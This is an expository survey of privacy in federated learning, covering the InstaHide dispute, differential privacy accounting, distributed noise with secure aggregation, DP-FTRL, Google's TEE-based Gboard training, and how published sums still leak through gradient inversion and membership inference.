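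The first objection is a real limit on the evidence, but it makes protection depend on the update rather than the encoding, and InstaHide was supposed to help because updates leak. The second objection is weak because, at the rental price behind Carlini's $20 estimate, 2,000 hours would cost about $3,300, which is not much for 50,000 medical scans.

Carlini also quotes a blog post in which Sanjeev Arora, the paper's senior author, wrote that InstaHide "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA". Carlini objected that the paper had not said this before the attack. His own post originally also faulted the designers for not withdrawing from the prize. He later added an update saying that the designers had told the prize committee about the attack and that the committee made the award with full knowledge of it.

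Both sides accept that useful security can rest on unproved assumptions. Carlini grants that nobody has proved RSA or the standard cipher AES secure. But their designers kept them simple so that others could analyse them, RSA users can choose longer keys for more security, and cryptographers replace a cipher once it shows weaknesses. The proofs for secure aggregation also depend on an unproved assumption, but they specify exactly which problem an attacker would have to solve. Carlini sees nothing comparable in InstaHide, where raising $k$ does not help.

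Huang and colleagues likened InstaHide's guarantee to the one behind online shopping, since in both cases an attacker has to solve a hard computational problem. The comparison fails because online shopping relies on problems believed to be hard for randomly chosen keys, while the theorem cited for InstaHide covers only the worst case. Huang and colleagues also accept that InstaHide reveals a good deal, such as that a picture shows a dog, and hope that it hides enough of the rest. In their view, classical cryptography doesn't allow such partial protection because it requires hiding everything.

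After the attack, they replaced the original conjecture with the claim that the work of recovering $n$ private images, each of which may have been encoded many times, grows faster than $n^3$. This is a much weaker claim than $N^{k-2}$, but an attacker could refute it by recovering the images in less time.

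## The case for adding noise, inside encryption or secure hardware

InstaHide's critics had to work out what the method was meant to hide. Differential privacy (DP), by contrast, starts from a precise statement of how much a result may reveal about one person, and its advocates accept noise in return for that guarantee. They point out that a result computed without noise can expose someone even if nobody sees the inputs.

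Suppose the three hospitals recount their patients every week and mask their counts perfectly. One week the total is 42, and the next week it is 43. A neighbour who knows that the hospitals tested only one new person in between learns that person's diagnosis. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberate version of this, in which an operator runs the same analysis with and without one person's data and compares the results. If the hospitals had added noise with a standard deviation of 4.8 to each total, as in the earlier example, the noise in the difference between the totals would have a standard deviation of about 6.8, so a change of one patient would not stand out.

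The DP bound also holds regardless of what an observer already knows or what people later do with the result. For example, Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses the same language model to suggest the next word and to run Smart Compose, which suggests longer phrases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that Smart Compose therefore has the same guarantee without further noise.

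### How privacy losses add up

A secrecy proof covers each weekly count separately and gives no warning that two of them together expose a patient. DP has a rule for adding up such losses. The rule is simplest in a variant called zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), which Google uses for Gboard. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of results with and without one person's data. Their Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

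averages the likelihood ratio instead of capping it. A procedure satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if this divergence is at most $\rho\alpha$ for every $\alpha > 1$, whichever of the two distributions comes first. If one person can change the answer by at most $\Delta$, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

and the values of $\rho$ for successive results simply add up.

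With $\Delta = 1$ and $\sigma = 4.8$, each weekly count costs $\rho = 0.0217$, and a year of counts costs 1.13. To compare this with the usual privacy budget, one can use the bound

$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

For $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the year's total is about $\varepsilon = 8.3$. Adding up 52 weekly budgets of $\varepsilon = 1$ would have given $\varepsilon = 52$.

### What critics object to

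Critics say that practical privacy budgets are often too large to guarantee much. In the roughly 70 studies that Wei and colleagues tabulate, $\varepsilon$ ranges from about 0.01 to 1,000, and many experiments go up to 10 or more. Several Gboard models have $\rho = 0.89$, which Xu and colleagues convert to $\varepsilon = 9.01$ with $\delta = 10^{-10}$, a level at which the DP inequality alone rules out very little.

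This objection arises partly from converting $\rho$ to $\varepsilon$. The $\varepsilon$ figure has to cover results so rare that they would occur once in ten billion runs. For Gaussian noise, one can calculate the best observer's success rate directly from $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.89$, an observer who starts from even odds and knows everything else about the data guesses correctly at most 75 percent of the time. That is weaker protection than many people would expect from a privacy guarantee, but it still leaves the observer far from certain.

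Another objection is that DP guards against the worst case. Designers must add enough noise to protect the most unusual person from the best-informed attacker, although most people are harder to single out and most attackers know less. Advocates can reply that unusual people need protection most. But the noise and the clipping that comes with it reduce accuracy for everyone, especially when few people take part.

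Google researchers McMahan and Thakurta (2022) wrote in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* that they were far from being able to say the method was possible for most models or products. They still consider training with even a very large $\rho$ a substantial step forward, because designers must then limit each user's influence and can measure later improvements.

### Sharing the noise among 10,000 clients

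The amount of noise depends on who adds it. In central DP, the server collects the updates and adds noise to their sum. This protects people from anyone who sees the model, but not from the server. In local DP, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update before the server sees it. In distributed DP, each client adds just a little noise, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the noisy sum.

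Take 10,000 clients, and call two datasets neighbours if they are the same except that one client's update is replaced by zeros. Each client clips its update to length $C$, so switching between neighbours changes the sum by at most $C$. Let $\sigma$ be the noise this change requires. Under local DP, the server sees each update separately, and replacing one with zeros also changes it by up to $C$, so every client has to add the full $\sigma$. Independent noise adds up in variance, which gives the sum a standard deviation of

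$$\sqrt{10{,}000\,\sigma^2} = 100\,\sigma$$

If secure aggregation hides the individual updates, only the sum needs the full amount, and each client can add $\sigma/100$:

$$\sqrt{10{,}000\,(\sigma/100)^2} = \sigma$$

| Arrangement | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Central DP | none | $\sigma$ |
| Local DP | $\sigma$ | $100\sigma$ |
| Distributed DP | $\sigma/100$ | $\sigma$ |

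If neighbours were defined by replacing one client's update with any other allowed value, the noise would double in every row and the ratio would stay at 100.

In the earlier example of ten thousand hospitals with 14 patients each, hiding a whole hospital required noise of 240, or 0.17 percent of the total. Under local DP, the noise in the total would be 24,000, or 17 percent. Under distributed DP, each hospital adds noise of 2.4, and the total is as accurate as with a trusted server.

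This reduction in noise depends entirely on the masks or encryption. Anyone who could read one hospital's message would learn its count give or take 2.4, which hides very little. That hospital's protection, measured by $\rho$, would be 10,000 times weaker.

### Adding noise to whole numbers

Masks work on whole numbers, so a client cannot simply add noise from an ordinary bell curve. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) uses a bell curve defined only on the whole numbers. It gives each whole number $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{-x^2/2s^2}$, where $s$ sets the width.

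Before adding this noise, the client has to turn its update into whole numbers without letting any entry get too large. It clips the update, flips the signs of its entries at random, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix that spreads large entries over the whole list. For example, (8, 0, 0, 0) can become (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same Euclidean length, but its largest entry is half as big. The server knows the matrix and which signs were flipped, so it can undo the multiplication and the sign flips on the sum.

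The client then scales the entries and rounds each one up or down at random, so that 2.3 becomes 3 with 30 percent probability and 2 otherwise. Rounding this way is correct on average, but it can lengthen the update, and a longer update needs more noise. If the rounded update is too long, the client rounds again. It then adds the discrete noise, wraps the result around the modulus and passes it to secure aggregation.

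Discrete Gaussian draws, unlike ordinary Gaussian ones, do not add up to exactly another draw of the same kind, a difference some earlier work ignored. Kairouz and colleagues prove that the difference is tiny as long as each client's noise is not too small compared with the rounding steps. For two draws with a variance of 3, the probability of each possible sum is within about one part in a trillion of the discrete Gaussian value. Because each client adds only a hundredth of the total noise, the steps must be fine, which takes more bits per entry. In their experiments, 16 bits were enough to nearly match central DP.

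The guarantee counts only clients that really add their noise. If each of $n$ honest clients adds noise of $\sigma_c$, the budget is roughly

$$\rho \approx \frac{C^2}{2n\sigma_c^2}$$

If 1,000 of the 10,000 clients drop out, $\rho$ rises by 11 percent. If half the clients secretly work for the server and leave out their noise, $\rho$ doubles.

Google used this approach for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that guesses which words a user wants to select. In *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) report that 12 bits per parameter were enough to match the accuracy of central DP. However, they chose the noise to preserve the model's quality, and $\varepsilon$ ended up in the hundreds, which is so large that the formal bound rules out almost nothing.

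Hartmann and Kairouz found that even small amounts of noise more than halved the model's memorisation of planted examples. This supports the view that the bound can greatly overstate the actual leakage, although the test covers only one kind of leak. They also warn that a malicious server could defeat the guarantee by interfering with the key exchange or adding enough fake clients that contribute no noise.

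### Noise that cancels in later rounds

In the usual method, the server adds fresh noise in every round of training. It can keep this noise small if it picks clients at random and keeps its choices secret, because an attacker is then unsure whether a given person took part. But phones join when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so the server cannot draw a truly random sample.

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't need random sampling, called differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader (DP-FTRL). The model after each round depends on the running total of all updates so far, so the method keeps the noise in that total small, even if that makes individual steps noisier.

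For four rounds, the server draws separate noise for each round, for rounds 1 and 2 together, for rounds 3 and 4 together, and for all four. It then uses as few of these draws as possible:

| After round | Sums used | Noise in the running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | round 1 | $\eta_1$ |
| 2 | rounds 1–2 | $\eta_{12}$ |
| 3 | rounds 1–2, round 3 | $\eta_{12} + \eta_3$ |
| 4 | rounds 1–4 | $\eta_{1234}$ |

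In round 2, the server removes $\eta_1$ and adds $\eta_{12}$, so the noise in one round partly cancels the noise from an earlier one.

With 1,024 rounds, each update now enters 11 sums, so each noise draw has to be larger. If each client takes part once, every draw needs a variance of $11\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that independent draws would need. But no running total uses more than ten draws, so its variance is at most $110\sigma^2$, compared with $1{,}024\sigma^2$ for independent noise after the last round. The standard deviations are about $10.5\sigma$ and $32\sigma$.

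On standard test datasets, DP-FTRL was more accurate than the usual method at moderate and large $\varepsilon$, even when the usual method benefited from random sampling. At small $\varepsilon$, it needed somewhat more computation to match the usual method's accuracy. The paper's first published version underestimated the privacy loss in some of its tests because it overlooked that a person who takes part repeatedly can enter the same sum more than once. The correction raised the $\varepsilon$ at which DP-FTRL becomes more accurate than the usual method in long training runs.

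Google first used DP-FTRL in a product to predict the next word for Gboard users in Spain. According to McMahan and Thakurta, the model had about 1.3 million parameters and trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 devices per round. Each device could take part at most once every 24 hours. The privacy guarantee was $\rho = 0.81$ and covered all the data on a device. Xu and colleagues later made devices wait 144 hours, which reduced $\rho$ to 0.35, and the predictions improved slightly.

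By 2023, Google had trained more than twenty Gboard models this way, with $\rho$ between 0.2 and 2, and it required DP for all future ones. In live tests in US English, users picked the model's suggestions 0.39 percent less often than those of the previous model without DP, while accuracy was 0.11 percent higher. So with millions of phones and a small model, adding noise had almost no effect on performance.

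### Keeping the noise secret from the server

In these keyboard models, the server added the noise. Xu and colleagues also trained two of them with secure aggregation, which hid individual updates from the server but still gave it the exact sum. Training with secure aggregation was also noticeably slower.

Ordinary secure aggregation cannot combine DP-FTRL with an untrusted server. Clients in round 1 could jointly add the noise $\eta_1$ without anyone knowing its value, but somebody has to remove it in round 2, when those clients may be offline. If the server knew $\eta_1$, it could subtract that noise from the round 1 result and read the exact sum.

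*Secure Stateful Aggregation*, by Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues, solves this by letting the server store encrypted totals that it cannot read. In each round, clients encrypt their updates and their noise, and the server adds them to form these totals. When the server needs a new model, it combines the stored totals without decrypting them, and the current clients jointly decrypt only the combination. In the four-round example, the server would see the first update plus $\eta_1$, and later the first two updates plus $\eta_{12}$, but never $\eta_1$ or $\eta_{12}$ alone.

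The decryption key has to outlast any single group of clients. Each group holds the key in shares and passes new shares to the next group before leaving. Other clients hold backup shares in case someone drops out. For updates with at least 100,000 entries, a client sends 1.7 to 3.5 times as much data as it would without protection.

This design is promising, but Ball and colleagues measured only communication. The server has to choose each group two rounds ahead, and clients need a trusted directory of one another's keys. The proof covers clients that follow the protocol, and they suspect but have not proved that the protocol also withstands malicious clients. Newer noise patterns work slightly better than the one they used but do not yet fit the whole-number arithmetic.

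### Training on encrypted data in secure hardware

Google has since moved Gboard training to a different design, which *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes. The server adds noise as in central DP, but does so inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so outsiders no longer have to trust Google's claim that it adds the noise. Google had already used the same architecture to compute statistics (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*).

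Devices in this system upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Each upload comes with an access policy, which contains the exact Python program that may process the data, along with digital fingerprints of the software that runs the program. Before uploading, the device checks that Google has published both the policy and the key-management software in a public log. The key-management service also runs in TEEs, and it gives the decryption key only to a TEE running a program the policy allows.

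Once enough data has arrived, one TEE runs the training program and sends parts of the work to other TEEs over encrypted connections. Google's operators can see which uploads the program uses in each round, but not their contents. They receive only what the program releases, normally versions of the model with noise already added. The keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, but the system enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

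The system must also stop the operators from running the same round repeatedly. Each run would add fresh noise, and averaging 100 results would reduce the noise tenfold. The key service therefore records the latest release. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart no earlier than round 200.

Fake clients are less useful to an attacker here than under distributed DP, because the program adds the full amount of noise itself and does not rely on other clients to contribute any. A device still cannot check whether the published program protects it properly, so someone has to read the code and work out the guarantee. Operators may also load settings and data-processing steps that Google does not publish, so auditors must check that the guarantee holds whatever these contain.

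The drawback is that the raw data now leaves the phone, although encrypted. If the hardware protection fails, an attacker could get the training data, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known weaknesses. The SafetyCore system that Gascón and Raykova describe avoids this risk, but it computes only sums, whereas a TEE that trains a model needs to read the examples.

### What the new system changed for Gboard

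Collecting the data first allowed many more devices to contribute. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices in 3,000 rounds over 38 days. It favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

The new system can also schedule each device's turns to keep the privacy loss low. One English model trained on 11.8 million uploads, using 6,500 per round. Using every upload once takes about 1,800 rounds at that rate, so no device needed more than three turns in 5,000 rounds. In the old system, a device could have had up to eight turns, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. To keep the privacy loss to $\rho = 0.232$ after 5,000 rounds, the old system would have needed noise 9.54 times the clipping limit, while the new system needed 5.16 times.

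Daly and colleagues then compared an English model from the new system with the one already in use, in a live test with 3.5 million devices per group. The best new model had $\rho = 0.215$, compared with 0.641 for the existing one after adjusting for a difference in the noise method. That lowers the best-informed observer's chance of correctly guessing whether a device took part from about 71 percent to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for blind guessing. Users typed equally fast and corrected suggested words equally often with both models. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

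Both models used DP, so the test shows that Google could strengthen the guarantee without making typing worse. It does not measure how DP affects typing compared with training without noise. Daly and colleagues tried only one training configuration per model, so better results may be possible. For example, the Japanese model had enough uploads for about 2,700 rounds, so training for 3,000 meant that some devices contributed twice. Stopping just before any device repeated would have allowed less noise for the same privacy budget.

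So far, Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between them.

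## Does the sum still expose individuals?

Masking and encryption hide each client's update inside a sum, which prevents some damaging attacks. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) show how much a single exposed update can reveal. From one client's gradient, which masking would have hidden from the server, an honest-but-curious server recovered 94 to 100 percent of the photographs in batches of up to 128, exactly and with their labels. The client had taken only one training step, and the network's first layer was fully connected.

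Neither masking nor encryption limits what the sum itself reveals, as the example of the three hospitals showed. A larger group does hide its members better on average, as defenders of exact sums expect, but some members remain much more exposed than others.

### What the sum reveals on average

Elkordy and colleagues measured the exposure with mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For a client's data $X$ and the published sum $Y$, it is

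$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

The entropy $H(X)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the data before seeing the sum, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose each client holds the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely, so each answer contains one bit of information. If two clients publish how many of them said yes, the total reveals half a bit about each answer on average, because a total of 0 or 2 reveals both answers and a total of 1 gives no information about which client said yes. With ten clients, the total reveals 0.08 bits about each answer, and with a hundred clients, 0.007 bits.

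Elkordy and colleagues prove that the leakage from model updates shrinks in a similar way. In one round, the sum reveals at most

$$I \;\le\; \frac{c\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log_2\frac{N}{N-1}$$

bits about one client's update. $N$ is the number of clients, $B$ is the number of examples each client uses, and $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. The second term is the exact leakage when all updates follow the same bell curve. The sum then has a variance of $N$ units, and $N-1$ of them remain when someone learns one client's update. The first term corrects for gradients that do not follow a bell curve, and the constant $c$ depends on how far they depart from it. For large $N$, doubling the number of clients roughly halves both terms.

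If clients drop out or collude with the server, $N$ counts only the honest clients that remain. The bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds a client joins.

The theorem assumes that each client takes a single gradient step per round, that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and that the gradients are statistically well behaved. Elkordy and colleagues justify the last assumption with models of training that exclude many modern networks, including those with ReLU, a very common building block. They give no value for $c$, so the theorem shows how quickly the leakage shrinks but not how large it is.

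### Estimates for digits and photographs

Elkordy and colleagues estimated the leakage by training a small neural network to detect how strongly the sum depends on one client's update. This estimate can be too low if the network misses part of the dependence. They used the same method to estimate that a handwritten digit from MNIST contains 567 bits of information and a small CIFAR-10 photograph 1,403 bits.

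The tests covered groups of 2 to 50 clients. In groups of more than 20, the estimated leakage per round fell below a few percent of the data each client had used. The table converts these percentages into bits.

| Training method and data | Images each client used | Leakage per round | In bits | Bits in one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, MNIST | 32 | under 2% | under 363 | 567 |
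| One gradient step, CIFAR-10 | 32 | under 5% | under 2,245 | 1,403 |
| Federated averaging, MNIST | 1,200 | under 0.1% | under 680 | 567 |
| Federated averaging, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 1,403 | 1,403 |

The percentages look small because they compare the leakage with all the data the client holds. In three of the four rows, the limit is at least as large as the information in one complete image. The leaked bits may well be spread thinly over all the images, in which case nobody could reconstruct any of them, but the estimates do not rule out that most of the bits concern a single image.

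Larger batches also reduced leakage. With one gradient step and more than 20 clients, leakage was about 4 percent on MNIST and 12 percent on CIFAR-10 for batches of 16, and under 1 percent on both for batches of 256. Total leakage rose linearly with the number of rounds, so methods that need fewer rounds can leak less overall. By the time a simple MNIST model reached 85 percent accuracy, federated averaging had leaked 0.058 percent of a client's data, compared with 0.11 percent for the one-step method, which took more rounds.

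Elkordy and colleagues also ran a published reconstruction attack on the sums, and the recovered digits became less recognisable as more clients joined. The estimated leakage fell with more clients even when they held different kinds of data, a case the theorem does not cover.

In one comparison by Elkordy and colleagues, having many clients worked better than adding noise. With 1,000 clients and almost no noise ($\varepsilon = 5{,}000$), the leakage was 0.046 percent and the model was more than 90 percent accurate. Noise at $\varepsilon = 5$ reduced the leakage only to 0.034 percent, and even the weaker noise at $\varepsilon = 10$ lowered accuracy to below 50 percent. However, the test made noise look more harmful than it needs to be, because they clipped the combined update instead of each client's own, so the noise stayed equally large relative to the total however many clients took part.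 When each client clips its own update, as in the example with ten thousand hospitals, the noise shrinks relative to the total as more clients take part.

### Why an average does not protect an unusual person

In the yes-or-no example with ten clients, the total reveals only 0.08 bits about each answer on average. But about once in 500 times, all ten clients give the same answer, and the total reveals every client's answer.

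People with unusual data face a more lasting risk. In McMahan and colleagues' word-list model, for example, a rare surname that only one client typed changes a weight that no other client touches, so the change appears unaltered in the sum. Masking still hides which client sent it, but the surname itself may identify the person.

Elkordy and colleagues describe a similar case in which three clients' updates are zero in places where a fourth client's update is not. An observer can then tell with certainty which of two possible updates the fourth client sent, so no finite privacy budget $\varepsilon$ can describe the sum. They consider this pattern very unlikely in real training, and their theorem avoids it by assuming that all clients draw from the same distribution, so that no client has an unusual kind of data. A hospital that treats a disease no other hospital sees, and whose patients most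 need protection, doesn't fit this assumption.

Even an ordinary update may not be well hidden from an observer who only wants to confirm a suspicion. Trying to determine whether a certain person's record is in the data is called membership inference. *DeSIA* (2025), which studies published statistics outside federated learning, tests this by randomly keeping or removing a person's record and having the attacker guess which happened from a few published aggregates.

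Suppose an observer of the sum wants to know which of two candidate updates a client sent. Each update consists of 10,000 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 clients take part. The other 99 updates add noise with a standard deviation of about 10 to every entry, so a single entry provides little evidence. But the observer can combine the evidence from all 10,000 entries. The distance between the two candidates is about $\sqrt{2 \cdot 10{,}000} \approx 141$, or 14 times the standard deviation of the noise along the line that connects them. The observer would guess wrong less than once in a trillion attempts.

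For the same example, the second term of Elkordy and colleagues' bound gives about 72 bits. That is very little information about 10,000 numbers, but one bit is enough to choose between two candidates. So their reassuring result can be compatible with that of Ngo and colleagues (2024), whose *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* found that secure aggregation offers only weak protection, even in a single round. Ngo and colleagues too conclude that other clients' updates cannot easily hide an update with many entries.

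The example makes the observer's task easier than it usually is. Entries of real updates are correlated, so they provide less independent evidence. An observer also rarely knows two complete candidate updates. Finally, adding one record to a large dataset changes the update far less than replacing the whole dataset would.

Some researchers now test their own results for this kind of exposure. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a method for finding patterns shared across immune-cell data from several institutions. It uses secure aggregation but still includes a membership test on the merged result.

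### Recovering other clients' sentences

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack in which one client recovered up to 80.2 percent of the other clients' training sentences word for word.

Their attacker is honest but curious and sees only what every client sees. It needs the current model to train, so it receives each new version. The difference between two successive versions shows the average of all clients' gradients. The attacker knows its own gradient, so it can work out the average of the others, just as East can work out that the other two hospitals have 35 patients between them.

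Hiding individual updates from the server does not hinder this attacker, who never had access to them. With masking or homomorphic encryption, the clients still receive the same new model. The attacker would be stopped only if clients never saw the model, as in Kanpak and colleagues' system, which keeps the trained layer encrypted.

Shrikanth and colleagues tested three language models, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, on film reviews, company emails and medical articles. The clients fine-tuned all of a model's weights, and the server took a plain average of their raw gradients. In the main tests, 4 to 32 clients each contributed 8 to 128 sentences or fragments of at most 16 tokens (words or parts of words).

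In one typical test, four clients trained Pythia-160M on 32 film-review sentences each. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly, or 78.1 percent, and produced no false ones. Earlier attacks on text recovered no complete sentences in any of these tests. One of those attacks was DAGER, which Gu and colleagues had used to test selective encryption. For groups of 64 sentences, the new attack took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

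Averaging more data did provide protection. With 512 sentences of up to 8 tokens in the average, the attacker recovered 41 to 43 percent, whether the sentences came from 64 clients with 8 each or from 4 clients with 128 each. In the largest tests, which averaged up to 65,536 tokens, recovery approached zero. This agrees with Elkordy and colleagues' finding that a sum leaks less about each part when it contains more data. The attack is therefore a much greater concern for a few hospitals or law firms than for Google's keyboard, which combined data from 6,500 phones per round and added noise.

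Longer texts were also harder to recover. With four clients and eight emails each, the attacker recovered every text when the length limit was 16 to 48 tokens. At a limit of 96 tokens, it recovered far fewer, and a third of the texts it accepted were wrong.

The attack also depends on the model's design. The three main models process each token through two parallel branches, while many other language models use the same components in sequence. A reduced version of the attack worked on GPT-2, which is sequential, but only 38 of the 57 sentences it accepted were exact. It found nothing when eight clients contributed 64 sentences each. On Mistral-7B, a larger sequential model, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences.

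Shrikanth and colleagues tried several possible defences on the test with 128 sentences:

| Change to training | Sentences recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Clipping the gradients | 100 |
| Weighting clients by the size of their data | 101 |
| FedAdam, a different way of updating the model | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, at every level tested | 0 |

Changing the number of local training steps or the learning rate didn't help either, in 20 settings. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might succeed where theirs failed. Similarly, the noise clearly disrupted this attack, but without clipping there is no guarantee it would stop others. Masking rounds each update, which might act like a little noise, so a test with real masks would be useful.

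### Comparing sums from different rounds

A security proof for one round gives little assurance about what someone can learn by combining many rounds. Suppose a different pair of the three hospitals reports each week, and each hospital's count stays the same. The totals are 19 for North and East, 30 for East and West, and 35 for North and West. These add up to 84, which counts each hospital twice, so the three have 42 patients together. Subtracting the 30 for East and West leaves 12 for North.

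*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) points out that the sums can expose individual clients because a different random group takes part in each round. The paper proves that if clients' contributions stayed the same and the server selected a fixed share of the clients each time, it could almost certainly recover every contribution after about as many rounds as there are clients. Real contributions change from round to round, but they change less as the model converges.

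So and colleagues ran a test with 40 clients, 8 of them per round. By comparing 40 rounds near the end of training, the server reconstructed each client's model with an average squared error of 0.17 percent. This is weaker evidence of exposure than it sounds, because a client's model consists mostly of the shared model, which the server already has. A squared error of 0.17 percent corresponds to an error of about 4 percent of the model's length, and the client's own update may be smaller than that.

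*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) tested a narrower attack that needs no full reconstruction. Five of 50 clients held a certain image, and the server tried to identify them. It saw only the sums from 300 rounds of 10 clients each, but it knew who took part and it also had similar images of its own.

Kerkouche and colleagues scored the guesses with the F1 measure, which is high only if the server finds most of the five clients and names few others. Naming all 50 clients would score 18 percent. Their method scored up to 86 percent. They also used it to infer whether a client was sabotaging the training with reversed updates. Across the main tests of both kinds, the lowest score was 69 percent. Detecting saboteurs is useful to an honest server, but it also shows that masks do not prevent the server from attributing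 information to particular clients.

The clients in these tests held small datasets, and the attack became less accurate when they held more images or when the number of clients rose from 50 to 200. Kerkouche and colleagues needed roughly two rounds per client for good results, and they note that any such method needs at least one round per client. An attack on ten million phones would therefore need at least ten million rounds, while Google's keyboard models trained for a few thousand. The attack is better suited to small groups of clients that train together for many rounds.

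More recent attacks, by a server in Ngo and colleagues' work and by a client in Shrikanth and colleagues', each needed only one round. All of these attackers follow the protocol, but a malicious server can do more by altering the model it sends out, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021).

So and colleagues propose a remedy for leakage across rounds. The server divides the clients into fixed teams, and each team takes part as a whole or not at all. With eight clients in four pairs, for example, the server can choose any two pairs for a round but can never select one member of a pair without the other. However many rounds it compares, it can at best narrow a sum down to a single pair. So and colleagues prove that every selection scheme with this guarantee must use such teams.

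The drawback is that one absent client keeps its whole team out. So and colleagues tested this with 120 clients, 12 per round, and individual dropout rates of 10 to 50 percent. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 photographs the models classified correctly.

| Selection of clients | Similar data on all clients | Mostly one class per client |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| Random, favouring clients that had taken part less | 65.1% | 47.9% |
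| Teams of 3 | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| Teams of 6 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Teams of 12 | 55.7% | 37.7% |

Small teams cost almost no accuracy. Teams of 12 did badly because all 12 members had to be available at once.

But small teams also give the least protection. The guarantee covers only how many updates stay mixed together, not how much the mixture reveals. In a team of three, two members who collude with the server can expose the third by subtracting their own updates from the sum. A team of six is not much larger than the groups of four from which Shrikanth and colleagues recovered most sentences.

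## Can the randomness already in training replace added noise?

Gaussian noise stopped the sentence-recovery attack by Shrikanth and colleagues at every level they tested, but *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) lists such noise among the main causes of accuracy loss in private training. Training already involves randomness, since clients draw random batches of records, and the sum mixes each client's update with everyone else's. If this variation satisfied the definition of differential privacy (DP), secure aggregation would provide output privacy without added noise.

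Elkordy and colleagues showed that the variation limits leakage on average, but they did not determine whether it could satisfy DP, which has to hold in the worst case. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) shows that the variation can satisfy DP, but under conditions that real training almost never meets.

### A direction in which nothing varies

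Suppose a model has only two parameters. In the sum of the other clients' updates, the first entry varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, but the second is always 0. One client's update is (3, 1) if it has a certain record and (3, 0) if it doesn't. If the server sees a total of (57, 1), the second entry shows that the client has the record, whatever the first entry is. No finite $\varepsilon$ holds here, as in the four-client case that Elkordy and colleagues describe.

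Checking each parameter separately is not enough. If the other clients' two entries vary but are always equal, as in (50, 50) or (61, 61), the server can cancel them by subtracting one entry of the total from the other. The difference is 2 with the record and 3 without it, so the server can tell whether the record was included.

Zhang and colleagues derive a general condition for hiding one record from an honest-but-curious server that sees only the sum. The gradient of any record a client might hold instead must be a combination of the gradients already present. Otherwise, replacing the record can give the sum values that were impossible before. They note that a malicious server breaks this condition when it sends clients different models, as in the attack by Pasquini and colleagues.

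Ordinary random batches fail even when the condition holds, because a client can form only finitely many batches. If three records have gradients 1, 2 and 4 and the client adds two of them, the possible sums are 3, 5 and 6. If the third gradient is 5 instead of 4, the possible sums are 3, 6 and 7. Anyone who knows the other two records and sees a 7 can tell that the third gradient is 5 rather than 4.

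### How much variation is enough

Zhang and colleagues change the sampling to get a guarantee. In each step, a client gives all its $D$ records random weights drawn from a bell curve with mean $1/D$ and variance $1/(BD)$. This imitates the variation of ordinary batches of size $B$, but makes the weighted sum follow a bell curve as well.

The covariance matrix of an update describes how its entries vary together. Its eigenvalues are the variances along independent directions, so the smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the direction with the least randomness. In the two-parameter example, the eigenvalues for the other clients' sum are 100 and 0.

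Let $C$ be the clipping limit for each gradient, and let $\Lambda$ be the sum of all clients' smallest eigenvalues, each multiplied by $B$. Zhang and colleagues prove that one round satisfies

$$\varepsilon_\alpha = \left(\frac{2\alpha B C^2}{D^2} + \frac{\alpha C^2}{(\alpha-1)D}\right)\frac{1}{\Lambda - \alpha C^2/D}$$

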